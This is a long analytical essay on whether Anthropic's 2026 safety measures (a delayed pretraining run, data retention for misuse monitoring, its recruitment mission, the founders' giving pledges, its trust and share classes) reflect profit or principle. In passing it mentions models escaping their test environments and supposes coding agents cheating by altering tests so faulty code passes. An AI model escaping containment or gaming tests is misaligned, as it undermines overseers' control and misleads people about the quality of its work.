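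EconoTimes reported this on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would move from November to January. The two accounts may describe the same delay. If so, investors could already have known about part of it when Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which would make the rise even weaker evidence that the market rewards caution.

Protecting the weights improves safety, because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A competitor that stole the weights could offer much the same product without paying to develop it. That would be worse for Anthropic than distillation, which yields only an imperfect copy.

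Suppose the delay cost $450 million and reduced the chance of a theft by three percentage points. The delay would pay for itself if a theft cost Anthropic at least $15 billion, which is less than 2% of the value investors put on the company in May 2026. A company with no interest in public safety could easily have chosen to delay on that basis.

Anthropic made other changes with the same double benefit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the company now requires highly restricted computing environments for its most sensitive models, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also restricted Fable 5's help with building frontier AI, including pretraining systems and specialised chips. Those restrictions may slow a dangerous race, but they also deny competitors a useful engineering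 tool.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a November essay in which Amodei mentioned a less visible cost. Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of a new frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Customers would not have noticed this restriction, so it could win their trust only once Anthropic told them about it. It may still have saved the company from an embarrassing accident, since models had often escaped their test environments that summer.

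### How much a month's delay could cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and over 80% of it, or about $4.5 billion a month, came from model versions released in the previous six months. If all those versions had come out a month late, and customers had spent nothing on other Claude models instead, Anthropic would have lost about $4.5 billion.

That figure is an upper limit, because most customers would have kept using the previous version. The delay would have cost Anthropic only the difference between what customers would have spent on the new model and what they spent on the old one. Anthropic would have lost $450 million in revenue if they had spent 90% as much on the old model, or about $1.35 billion if they had spent 70% as much. The lost profit would have been smaller, since Anthropic would have needed less computing power to serve them.

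Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough check on these figures. According to Mowshowitz, third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, or about 13% a month. If new models caused all of that growth and a late release delayed it by a month, Anthropic would have earned about $650 million less each month until it caught up. New models can't have been the only cause, so the true figure should be lower, but a delay that the company never made up would keep costing it money for a long time.

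Postponing training also differs from postponing a release. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still buy all of Anthropic's current models. Any loss comes months later, when the next model is due, and by then Anthropic may have made up some of the time. Its other research can continue, and it may be able to use the idle training chips to serve customers. The main commercial danger is that a competitor releases a better model before Anthropic's next one is ready.

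The $4.5 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's sacrifice. A loss in the hundreds of millions is more plausible, and the company got better protection for its property in return.

### Data retention on Fable

Some of Anthropic's precautions drove customers away. Many businesses in regulated industries use AI models only under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the supplier checks each request for misuse and then discards it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it stopped offering this on its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers that already had zero retention.

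According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the reason for retaining data was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, or a spy may divide an operation into harmless-looking tasks. Software that examines each request separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Anthropic promised that its staff would read a conversation only if the system flagged serious harm or the customer asked them to in writing, and that it would record every such access.

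Even with these promises, many firms that understood the security argument still couldn't use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a firm letting Anthropic store its data would have to notify its own customers and rework contracts. Many firms also had to follow rules about who could see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

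Data retention mostly protects people whom an attacker might harm, while the customer gives up some confidentiality. Monitoring can also protect the customer, for example by revealing that a thief is using its stolen password. But because a bank and a safety researcher mean different things by "trust", monitoring how people use a developer's models may make the researcher trust the developer more and the bank trust it less.

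No public figure shows how much business Anthropic lost. Mowshowitz's possible reasons for the disappointing third quarter include Fable's data retention, unpopular versions of Claude Opus, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and perhaps a seasonal dip. The government's access order had also interrupted sales of Fable in June.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the change came while the company was preparing for its stock market listing. Customers now store the data in their own cloud accounts and encrypt it with their own keys. Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's, scans the stored conversations for patterns of misuse and sends any warning to the customer's security team. Anthropic's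 employees don't read the conversations. The company charges nothing for the system, but customers pay for the storage.

This solution keeps most of the monitoring and removes most of the objection. However, the warning goes to the customer, which works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's password or an agent has exceeded its instructions, but less well if the customer is misusing the model. The weakness may matter little for the firms that helped design the system, because large banks are unlikely to plan cyberattacks.

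The new system was not ready in September, and in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public beta arrived in late November. For nearly three months, Anthropic was willing to let some customers use Fable without the data retention that it had described in June as necessary for detecting certain attacks.

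Anthropic could have kept the rule for everyone until the replacement was ready and accepted the lost sales. Its decision suggests that it valued the extra monitoring of these customers less than the business it stood to lose. That is consistent with caring about safety, because the customers were fairly low-risk and Anthropic could still check their requests one at a time. But the June rule is better evidence than the September compromise that Anthropic had a motive other than profit, because the rule restricted customers that Anthropic knew had chosen zero retention. By September, Anthropic had found a way to satisfy those customers, and it filled the announcement with their praise.

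### Why businesses choose a supplier

Some survey evidence suggests that safety attracts business customers. In late 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked 600 American technology buyers why organisations moved to a new language model. Security and safety came first, at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and wider capabilities at 41%.

Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that buyers want what Anthropic is known for. The order of the answers means little, because a survey of 600 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points. More importantly, the first answer combined security with safety. Buyers worried that a supplier will leak their files and buyers worried about AI-assisted bioweapons would both have chosen it, and the reaction to Fable's data retention suggests that the worry about leaks is much more common.

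Menlo's mid-2025 survey put more emphasis on performance. It found that 11% of businesses had changed supplier in the previous year, and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. This is another reason to think a short delay would cost Anthropic much less than $4.5 billion, although Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its survey is not ideal evidence for this either.

Investors' figures can also come to look independent as other people repeat them. *Meet the father of Claude*, from inter.capital, credits Anthropic's governance and published safety research with making Claude the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. It also cites "independent enterprise survey data" that gives Claude 42% to 54% of business coding work, against about 21% for OpenAI. Those percentages match Menlo's results from 2025. Even if they are right, a large share of coding work is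 better evidence that Claude writes good code than that buyers value Anthropic's governance.

Payment records show what businesses buy more reliably than opinions do, but they don't show why. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By then Anthropic had become famous for its principles through the Pentagon dispute, but it had also released a strong new model in February. The customers Axios describes were worried about the bill. One executive called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential".

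Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* names trust, alongside cost, as something business buyers care about. That is an informed opinion, but nobody appears to have published a good estimate of how much more a business will pay for a safer model of equal ability. A company could find out by offering buyers a choice between models that differ only in price and measured safety. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to believe that safety helps Anthropic's sales, but not that it explains most of them.

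### Reputation and measured conduct

A reputation for safety should matter less when buyers can measure how safe a product is. In its information sheet, Anthropic cited studies on the Hugging Face Safety Leaderboard as evidence that Claude resisted attempts to bypass its safety controls better than other leading models. Leaderboard rankings can change whenever a developer releases a new model, while a company's reputation usually changes more slowly.

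Suppose a business gives agents from two developers the same 1,000 tasks and counts how often each one cheats, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes. If the agent from the developer with the stronger reputation for safety cheats 40 times and the other cheats 10 times, a business that wants reliable work should buy the agent that cheated less. The reputation would still help a buyer without test results, but it applies to the whole company, whose models can behave very differently from one another.

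A test like this would cover only one fault. Customers couldn't tell from a low cheating rate whether a developer guards its weights or would delay a dangerous model. A business can sensibly choose a supplier by its cheating rate, but it can infer little about the supplier's motives, because customers reward a low rate whatever the supplier's reason for achieving it.

A company that sells itself on safety also has more to lose from a visible failure, as Pan Am did. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warns that accidents with autonomous agents could damage businesses' trust and notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prevent accidents that customers would hear about, but much less reason to prevent harm that nobody could trace to Claude.

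| Ledger | Delayed training run (2026) | Data retention on Fable (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars in later sales, far below the $4.5 billion ceiling | Sales to regulated businesses, of unknown size, and the work of designing a replacement |
| Private returns | Protection of Anthropic's main property, enterprise trust, chips free for other work | Fewer damaging incidents and less legal risk; enterprise trust fell at first and partly recovered with the replacement |
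| What was foreseeable | The delay and the benefit of better security | Objections from customers that had chosen zero retention, though perhaps not how many would stay away |
| What a purely profit-seeking company would have done | Possibly the same, since a theft could have cost it far more. Weak evidence of motive | Probably exempted regulated customers from the start, as Anthropic did in September. Moderate evidence for the original rule, weaker once Anthropic suspended it |

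## Recruitment, pay and the founders' equity pledges

Employees may reward caution more reliably than customers do. If researchers who worry about AI will work for less at a careful company, or stay there longer, the company recovers part of what its safety measures cost.

### How a mission can pay for itself

Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year at a competitor, and would give up $150,000 of it to work somewhere that takes safety seriously. An employer with that reputation can hire the researcher for $850,000. If it hires 1,000 researchers with the same preference, it saves $150 million a year. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year is then profitable if the researchers would demand full pay without it.

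The saving depends on what the company must pay the last person it hires. If only 600 of the 1,000 care about safety and the company pays everyone equally, it has to pay each employee $1 million to fill the other 400 jobs. The committed 600 are then $150,000 better off than they would be elsewhere, so a competitor must offer more than $1.15 million to hire one away. The mission can therefore lower pay in a small company, but is more likely to reduce departures in a large one.

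In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers, including those they had turned down, and compared the offers each person received. Employers that let scientists publish their research offered roughly 20 to 25% less pay. Comparing different people would have hidden this discount, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. But publications also help a scientist find the next job, so some of the discount may have been an investment.

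Vanessa Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) used field experiments on two online job markets to test whether workers would accept less pay from a socially responsible employer. Burbano told a random selection of workers about the employer's socially responsible activities. On Elance, where freelancers bid for jobs, those who received the message asked for about 44% less pay than those who did not. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for small tasks, the best performers were willing to give up the most pay.

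For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 people. Describing the work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would have, and the people it attracted were more productive.

In the laboratory study *Pro-Social Missions and Worker Motivation* (2014), Fehrler and Kosfeld first let participants choose the mission of their job, and these participants worked no harder than a control group. In a second experiment, participants chose between a job with their preferred mission and an alternative. About a third took the mission even when it cost them money, and they worked substantially harder. A mission may therefore do little to motivate the average worker but still help an employer a lot if it attracts the minority who will give up money for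 it.

These were mostly small, short jobs, and a message about good works costs an employer much less than withholding a model does. The results make a mission discount plausible at AI companies but don't show how large it is. Anthropic probably benefited most when it was small. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees and advertises salaries similar to its competitors', so any remaining benefit is more likely to come from retaining employees.

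### Retention and Meta's offers

The venture capital firm SignalFire published the best-known figures on retention and recruitment in its *State of Talent Report* (2025). Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction, and almost eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse.

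Those ratios exaggerate Anthropic's appeal if they count moves without adjusting for the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and every engineer was equally likely to switch, three would leave OpenAI for Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. An eight-to-one flow would then mean that an OpenAI engineer was less than three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. Anthropic was also growing fast, and a company with many vacancies hires from everywhere.

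In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory. Altman said it had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Of the 11 recruits Meta listed in a memo at the end of June, seven had come from OpenAI, two from DeepMind and one from Anthropic, who had previously spent 11 years at Meta. If OpenAI had three times Anthropic's staff, equal rates of departure would have produced two or three recruits from Anthropic instead of one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

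Amodei told staff that Anthropic would not break its pay scale to match individual offers, and later said that many employees had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to speak to Mark Zuckerberg. That August, OpenAI promised special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. If Anthropic kept its people without paying similar bonuses, its mission may have saved it a large sum.

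However, Anthropic's employees also had a financial reason to stay. The company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion in May 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, equity worth $6.4 million at the start of that period was worth about $100 million by the end. Nobody could have counted on that rise in July 2025, but investors were already discussing a much higher valuation, and employees who left would have lost any unvested shares.

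Comparing companies gives weak evidence about whether rising equity keeps staff. In the two years before SignalFire's report, Anthropic's valuation had risen about fifteenfold and OpenAI's about tenfold, while the share price of Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, had risen by roughly half. DeepMind lost fewer people than OpenAI, though it should have lost far more if fast-rising equity were the main reason people stayed. But DeepMind had reportedly bound some British staff to contracts that kept them from joining a competitor for up to a year, and OpenAI had been through the dismissal and return of its chief executive, which could also explain the difference.

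Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, is a useful comparison because it was not known mainly for safety. Wired reported that Meta approached more than a dozen of the start-up's employees in 2025 and that all initially refused, though a co-founder moved to Meta that October. People can evidently turn down enormous offers because they like their colleagues, expect their shares to rise or don't want to work for Meta.

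The published data therefore can't separate the mission's appeal from the equity's. Better evidence may come in 2027, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until that spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Once they can, those with enough money to retire will have less financial reason to stay, so how many of them leave will be a better measure of the mission's appeal than SignalFire's figures.

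Anthropic also offers a benefit that appeals mainly to altruists. When employees pledge shares to charity, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff, so an employee who gives up one share can direct as many as four. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half the workforce takes part. Shareholders bear the cost of the match, which Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes as a non-cash expense in the company's accounts. For someone who planned to give anyway, the match is worth more than an equal cash bonus after tax, so it may be an efficient way to keep the employees who care most about doing good.

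### The founders' pledges

In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei's stated reason was the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth. Managers who sacrifice a company's profit mostly spend other people's money, whereas a personal sacrifice can show that they are willing to give up their own. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) estimates that each founder owns about 1.4% of the company. At that share, each founder loses about $14 million if Anthropic gives up $1 billion, but a founder who gives away $1 billion of shares loses the full amount, less any tax saving.

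A California founder who sold shares that had cost almost nothing would owe about 37% of the proceeds in federal and state tax. Giving $100 of those shares to charity would therefore cost the founder about $63 in spendable money, before counting any tax deduction against other income.

At the listing price, the seven pledges were worth $112 billion, or $16 billion per founder. The 20% that each founder would keep was worth about $4 billion. When the founders announced the pledge, Fortune (2026) put each one's net worth at about $3.7 billion, using a Forbes estimate based on an older valuation of the company. A founder who honours the pledge could therefore end up with more than $3.7 billion. The gift would still be enormous, but it need not reduce the founders' standard of living.

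The founders would also keep their voting control after fulfilling the pledge, although a separate trust can choose most of the board. Their jointly owned company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to any profit. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that founders keep their say over that share as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary voting shares they held at the listing. The pledge is therefore some evidence against greed but hardly any against a desire for power. Similarly, Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, but influence remained a possible motive.

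The pledge may not make the founders more willing to sacrifice profit for safety. They would personally keep only a fifth of any gain, but a founder who cares about the charities still wants the shares to be valuable. In the example of the $1 billion loss, about $11 million of each founder's $14 million loss would come out of future donations. A founder who expects those donations to save lives may be as reluctant to accept the loss as one who planned to spend the money on themselves.

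The pledges are still largely unfulfilled. The prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or recipients. They have a good excuse for delay, because most of their shares are locked up for up to a year after the listing. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, expects donors made rich by AI to act more urgently than earlier donors, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

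The prospectus lists 4.6 million shares that Amodei had already put into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. At the listing price they were worth about $380 million, or a little over 2% of what he had pledged. He can't take them back, but he still votes them by proxy, and the funds have no annual deadline for passing the money on to working charities. The other founders may have made gifts that the prospectus's table of voting power would not show.

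By contrast, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna transferred their whole stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to their spokesperson. They committed the money irrevocably before the listing, whereas the founders can still revoke their pledges and are deterred only by the embarrassment of doing so.

The founders receive status in return, and their generosity may help Anthropic recruit and calm critics of its wealth. A gift can also have political value. On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that one founder planned a large donation to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) notes that Bessent gave neither a name nor an amount. The donor may simply want to help children, but the gift would also please an administration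 that had tried to shut Anthropic out of federal business. Even a gift without such a benefit would be better evidence of generosity than of concern about AI safety, unless the founders directed the money to safety work.

### When safety-minded staff object

A company that recruits people who fear AI also employs people who may denounce it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had come from OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote in a post that AI's builders sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

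By leaving early, Coxon made it harder to dismiss the warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which might gain from a competitor's embarrassment, but a warning about the whole industry could hurt OpenAI too. The resignation is good evidence that his fear was sincere, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had behaved badly, since he told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

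Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, expecting to forfeit shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, so he lost nothing in the end. His refusal was still strong evidence of conviction, because the strength of such evidence depends on how much a person expects to lose.

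Anthropic could not easily portray Coxon as an outlier. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's candour is some evidence that Anthropic cares about more than its image, since otherwise it would have discouraged senior staff from agreeing with a critic that week.

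By November, some of Anthropic's former allies saw it as a threat. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters who demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its original vision, but the dispute could make it harder to hire from the community that supplied most of its early staff. Critics also fear Anthropic's success in attracting talented researchers, since those researchers help it build powerful models sooner.

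### Staff as enforcers

Employees who value restraint make it cheaper for a company to be careful, and because they might resign, they also make it expensive for the company to become less careful. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by breaking a safety promise, but 200 researchers would resign and each would cost $3 million to replace. Replacing them would cost $600 million, so the developer would keep the promise even if its managers cared only about profit.

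OpenAI has already suffered a loss of this kind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, although Nolan reports that personal conflicts with Altman also played a part. They started a competitor that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026.

If employees would resign over a broken safety promise, outsiders have more reason to believe the company will keep it. Keeping the promise is then weaker evidence of the managers' motives, though, because they may be doing so to avoid losing staff. The decision to hire those employees is better evidence, because a company that planned to abandon its safety commitments would have had reason to avoid recruits who were likely to resign publicly when it did. But in 2021, people worried about AI safety were also some of the most capable researchers Anthropic could hope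 to attract, so hiring them made commercial sense too.

Employees don't always push their company to be cautious. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many doubted the board's judgement or were loyal to Altman, but they also stood to profit from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Equity gives staff a reason to resist costly precautions, and Anthropic's employees now hold far more equity.

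Resignations can also weaken the pressure on a company. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when the people who care most about an organisation's quality leave first, it loses its most effective internal critics. Coxon gained a large audience by leaving but lost whatever influence he had inside the company. If those who agree with him follow, later managers will face fewer objections from staff. Employees who stay can still press for restraint, as some at OpenAI and Google did by backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. Anthropic's own staff will also have shares with limited voting rights. Employees' threat to leave is strongest while the company still needs people who are hard to replace.

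| Ledger | Recruiting through a safety mission | The founders' 80% pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | The safety measures that staff expect, the charity match, and the risk of public resignations | Nothing binding yet, beyond about $380 million of shares that Amodei has transferred; about $16 billion per founder at the listing price if they honour the pledges, less any tax saved |
| Private returns | Recruitment, probably longer stays, and possibly lower pay in the early years | Status, brand and easier recruitment, possibly political goodwill; the founders keep their voting control |
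| What was foreseeable | Loyal and able recruits, who might object if the company changed course; not the scale of the reaction to Coxon's resignation | Public admiration and the freedom to withdraw; probably not how far the shares would rise within the year |
| What a purely profit-seeking company or founder would have done | Advertised a similar mission, but perhaps hired fewer people likely to denounce it. Weak to moderate evidence of motive | Possibly made the same revocable promise. Weak evidence until the founders give the shares away, and even then better evidence of generosity than of concern for AI safety |

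## Governance structures that limit shareholders

Employees can restrain a company only while it needs them, and managers can change their minds. A company can make its restraint last longer by writing it into its legal documents, so that shareholders can't simply replace directors who give up profit for safety. If investors pay less for its shares as a result, the commitment costs the company capital. But limiting shareholders also benefits founders who want to stay in charge.

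### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware has offered since 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders, while those of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects, and against a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

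This duty is easy to satisfy. A Delaware court will accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no personal stake, and made a decision that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. Directors could meet this test whether they delayed a model for a year or released it at once.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with other interests; people its products might harm cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and most investors with that much stock would rather the company made more money. The status is also easy to drop, since a 2020 change in the law lets directors do so with a simple majority of shareholders' votes.

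A public benefit corporation may therefore sacrifice profit but is rarely required to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a second safeguard the company was adding, an independent body that would eventually choose most of its directors.

### The trust and the share classes

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a trust that would choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust exists to serve a purpose, unlike most trusts, which exist to benefit particular people.

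By the November 2026 listing, the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the arrangement "novel" and described five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, shared among all holders |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
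| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote fills the other three board seats, so the founders can fill them without anyone else's support. Public shareholders choose no directors, and the prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their votes matter only if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, in which case the founders' share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The trust's share never expires,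 but the founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it.

One of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven entirely on its own authority, short of a majority. Its seats can also stand empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that one had been vacant since May when Anthropic was preparing to list in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could usually break a tie.

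The trustees appoint their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. The four trustees at the time of the listing were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

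The trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under Anthropic's safety policy, Amodei and the executive responsible for the policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They need approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). In other cases, trustees who thought a release was reckless could advise against it or choose directors willing to stop it.

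### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a provision that Anthropic called a failsafe let a large enough majority of shareholders dismiss the trustees. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* and think it protected investors from trustees who might destroy the company's value. It also made the trustees less able to oppose investors.

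The new share classes seem to have moved this power to insiders. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would receive special shares to break ties on some corporate issues. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If so, the trust can force the founders to accept a loss only when enough employees side with it. Employees who fear AI might side with it, but their own shares give them a reason not to, as OpenAI's staff had in 2023. The voters will also change over time. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the special shares. Safety-minded employees who leave in protest for another developer would give up their say over the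 trust.

Outside shareholders have little chance of defending the trust in court. Sharma explains that to enforce its terms, they must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, and roughly a third of its stock carried no vote, so a group would need about $100 billion of voting shares. The trustees, the company and the founders can also sue, but if the founders were ignoring the trust, the trustees would probably have to sue alone.

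### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary to take outside investment and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Someone who invested $10 million could still make $1 billion, so the cap would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became enormously valuable.

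Once that began to look likely, investors asked for changes. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank promised up to $40 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. These terms are the best available evidence that limits on shareholders can cost an AI developer capital.

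OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can halt a release, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

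On paper, these limits are stricter than Anthropic's, and state officials can enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them. But the foundation's and the company's boards had nearly the same members when the new structure began, so it was unclear how often one board would overrule the other.

Investors got rid of the profit caps and accepted the foundation's power over the board. They had little choice about the foundation's power, because the attorneys general could have blocked a plan that removed it. Still, the outcome suggests that investors object more to a fixed limit on their profits than to a power that someone might use against them. For the same reason, OpenAI's decision to keep the foundation in charge is weak evidence of its managers' motives. Anthropic was never a charity, so it chose its trust freely.

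Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a similar legal form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. xAI raised $6 billion that May, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. There is no public evidence that investors had asked xAI for the change.

Keeping the status would have been a very small burden for xAI, since the duties are easy to satisfy and Musk controlled the company. Giving it up is therefore more informative than adopting it was, as with any safety measure that takes little effort. But xAI may have wanted less paperwork or fewer lawsuits, and a company can take precautions under any legal form.

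### What the listing can show about cost

Anthropic's listing was the largest test so far of whether investors would buy shares in a company that denies them control, and its structure evidently did not stop it from raising money. The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and seven companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from extra stock the banks had an option to sell.

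The structure may still have lowered the price. Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 but estimated that the details might lower it to 5.5 or raise it only to 8.5, the widest range on the scorecard. The uncertainties included whether the founders would take control and whether the trust would keep its status.

Nobody can observe what investors would have paid for an identical Anthropic without a trust. Suppose investors believed there was a 2% chance that the trust's directors would one day give up half the company's value. A fair discount would be 1%, or about $15 billion. That discount would be impossible to detect in the share price, which rose 17% on the first day, fell below the $83 offer price within a week and, according to Fortune, stood about 45% above it on 4 December.

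Even a precise estimate of the structure's effect on the share price would be ambiguous. If the structure did not lower the price, investors may have believed that caution is good for business, or they may have doubted that the trust would use its power. In the second case, a successful listing would suggest that the limits are weak. A better test would be how the share price reacts to an unexpected event that changes only the trust's power, such as a court ruling.

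The private buyers' willingness to go without votes is not strong evidence either. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they profit from its growth in other ways. Their contracts also give them rights that their shares don't. Zinner notes that Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards financing they had already promised, so nearly half of the $26 billion did not reflect a new decision to back the company.

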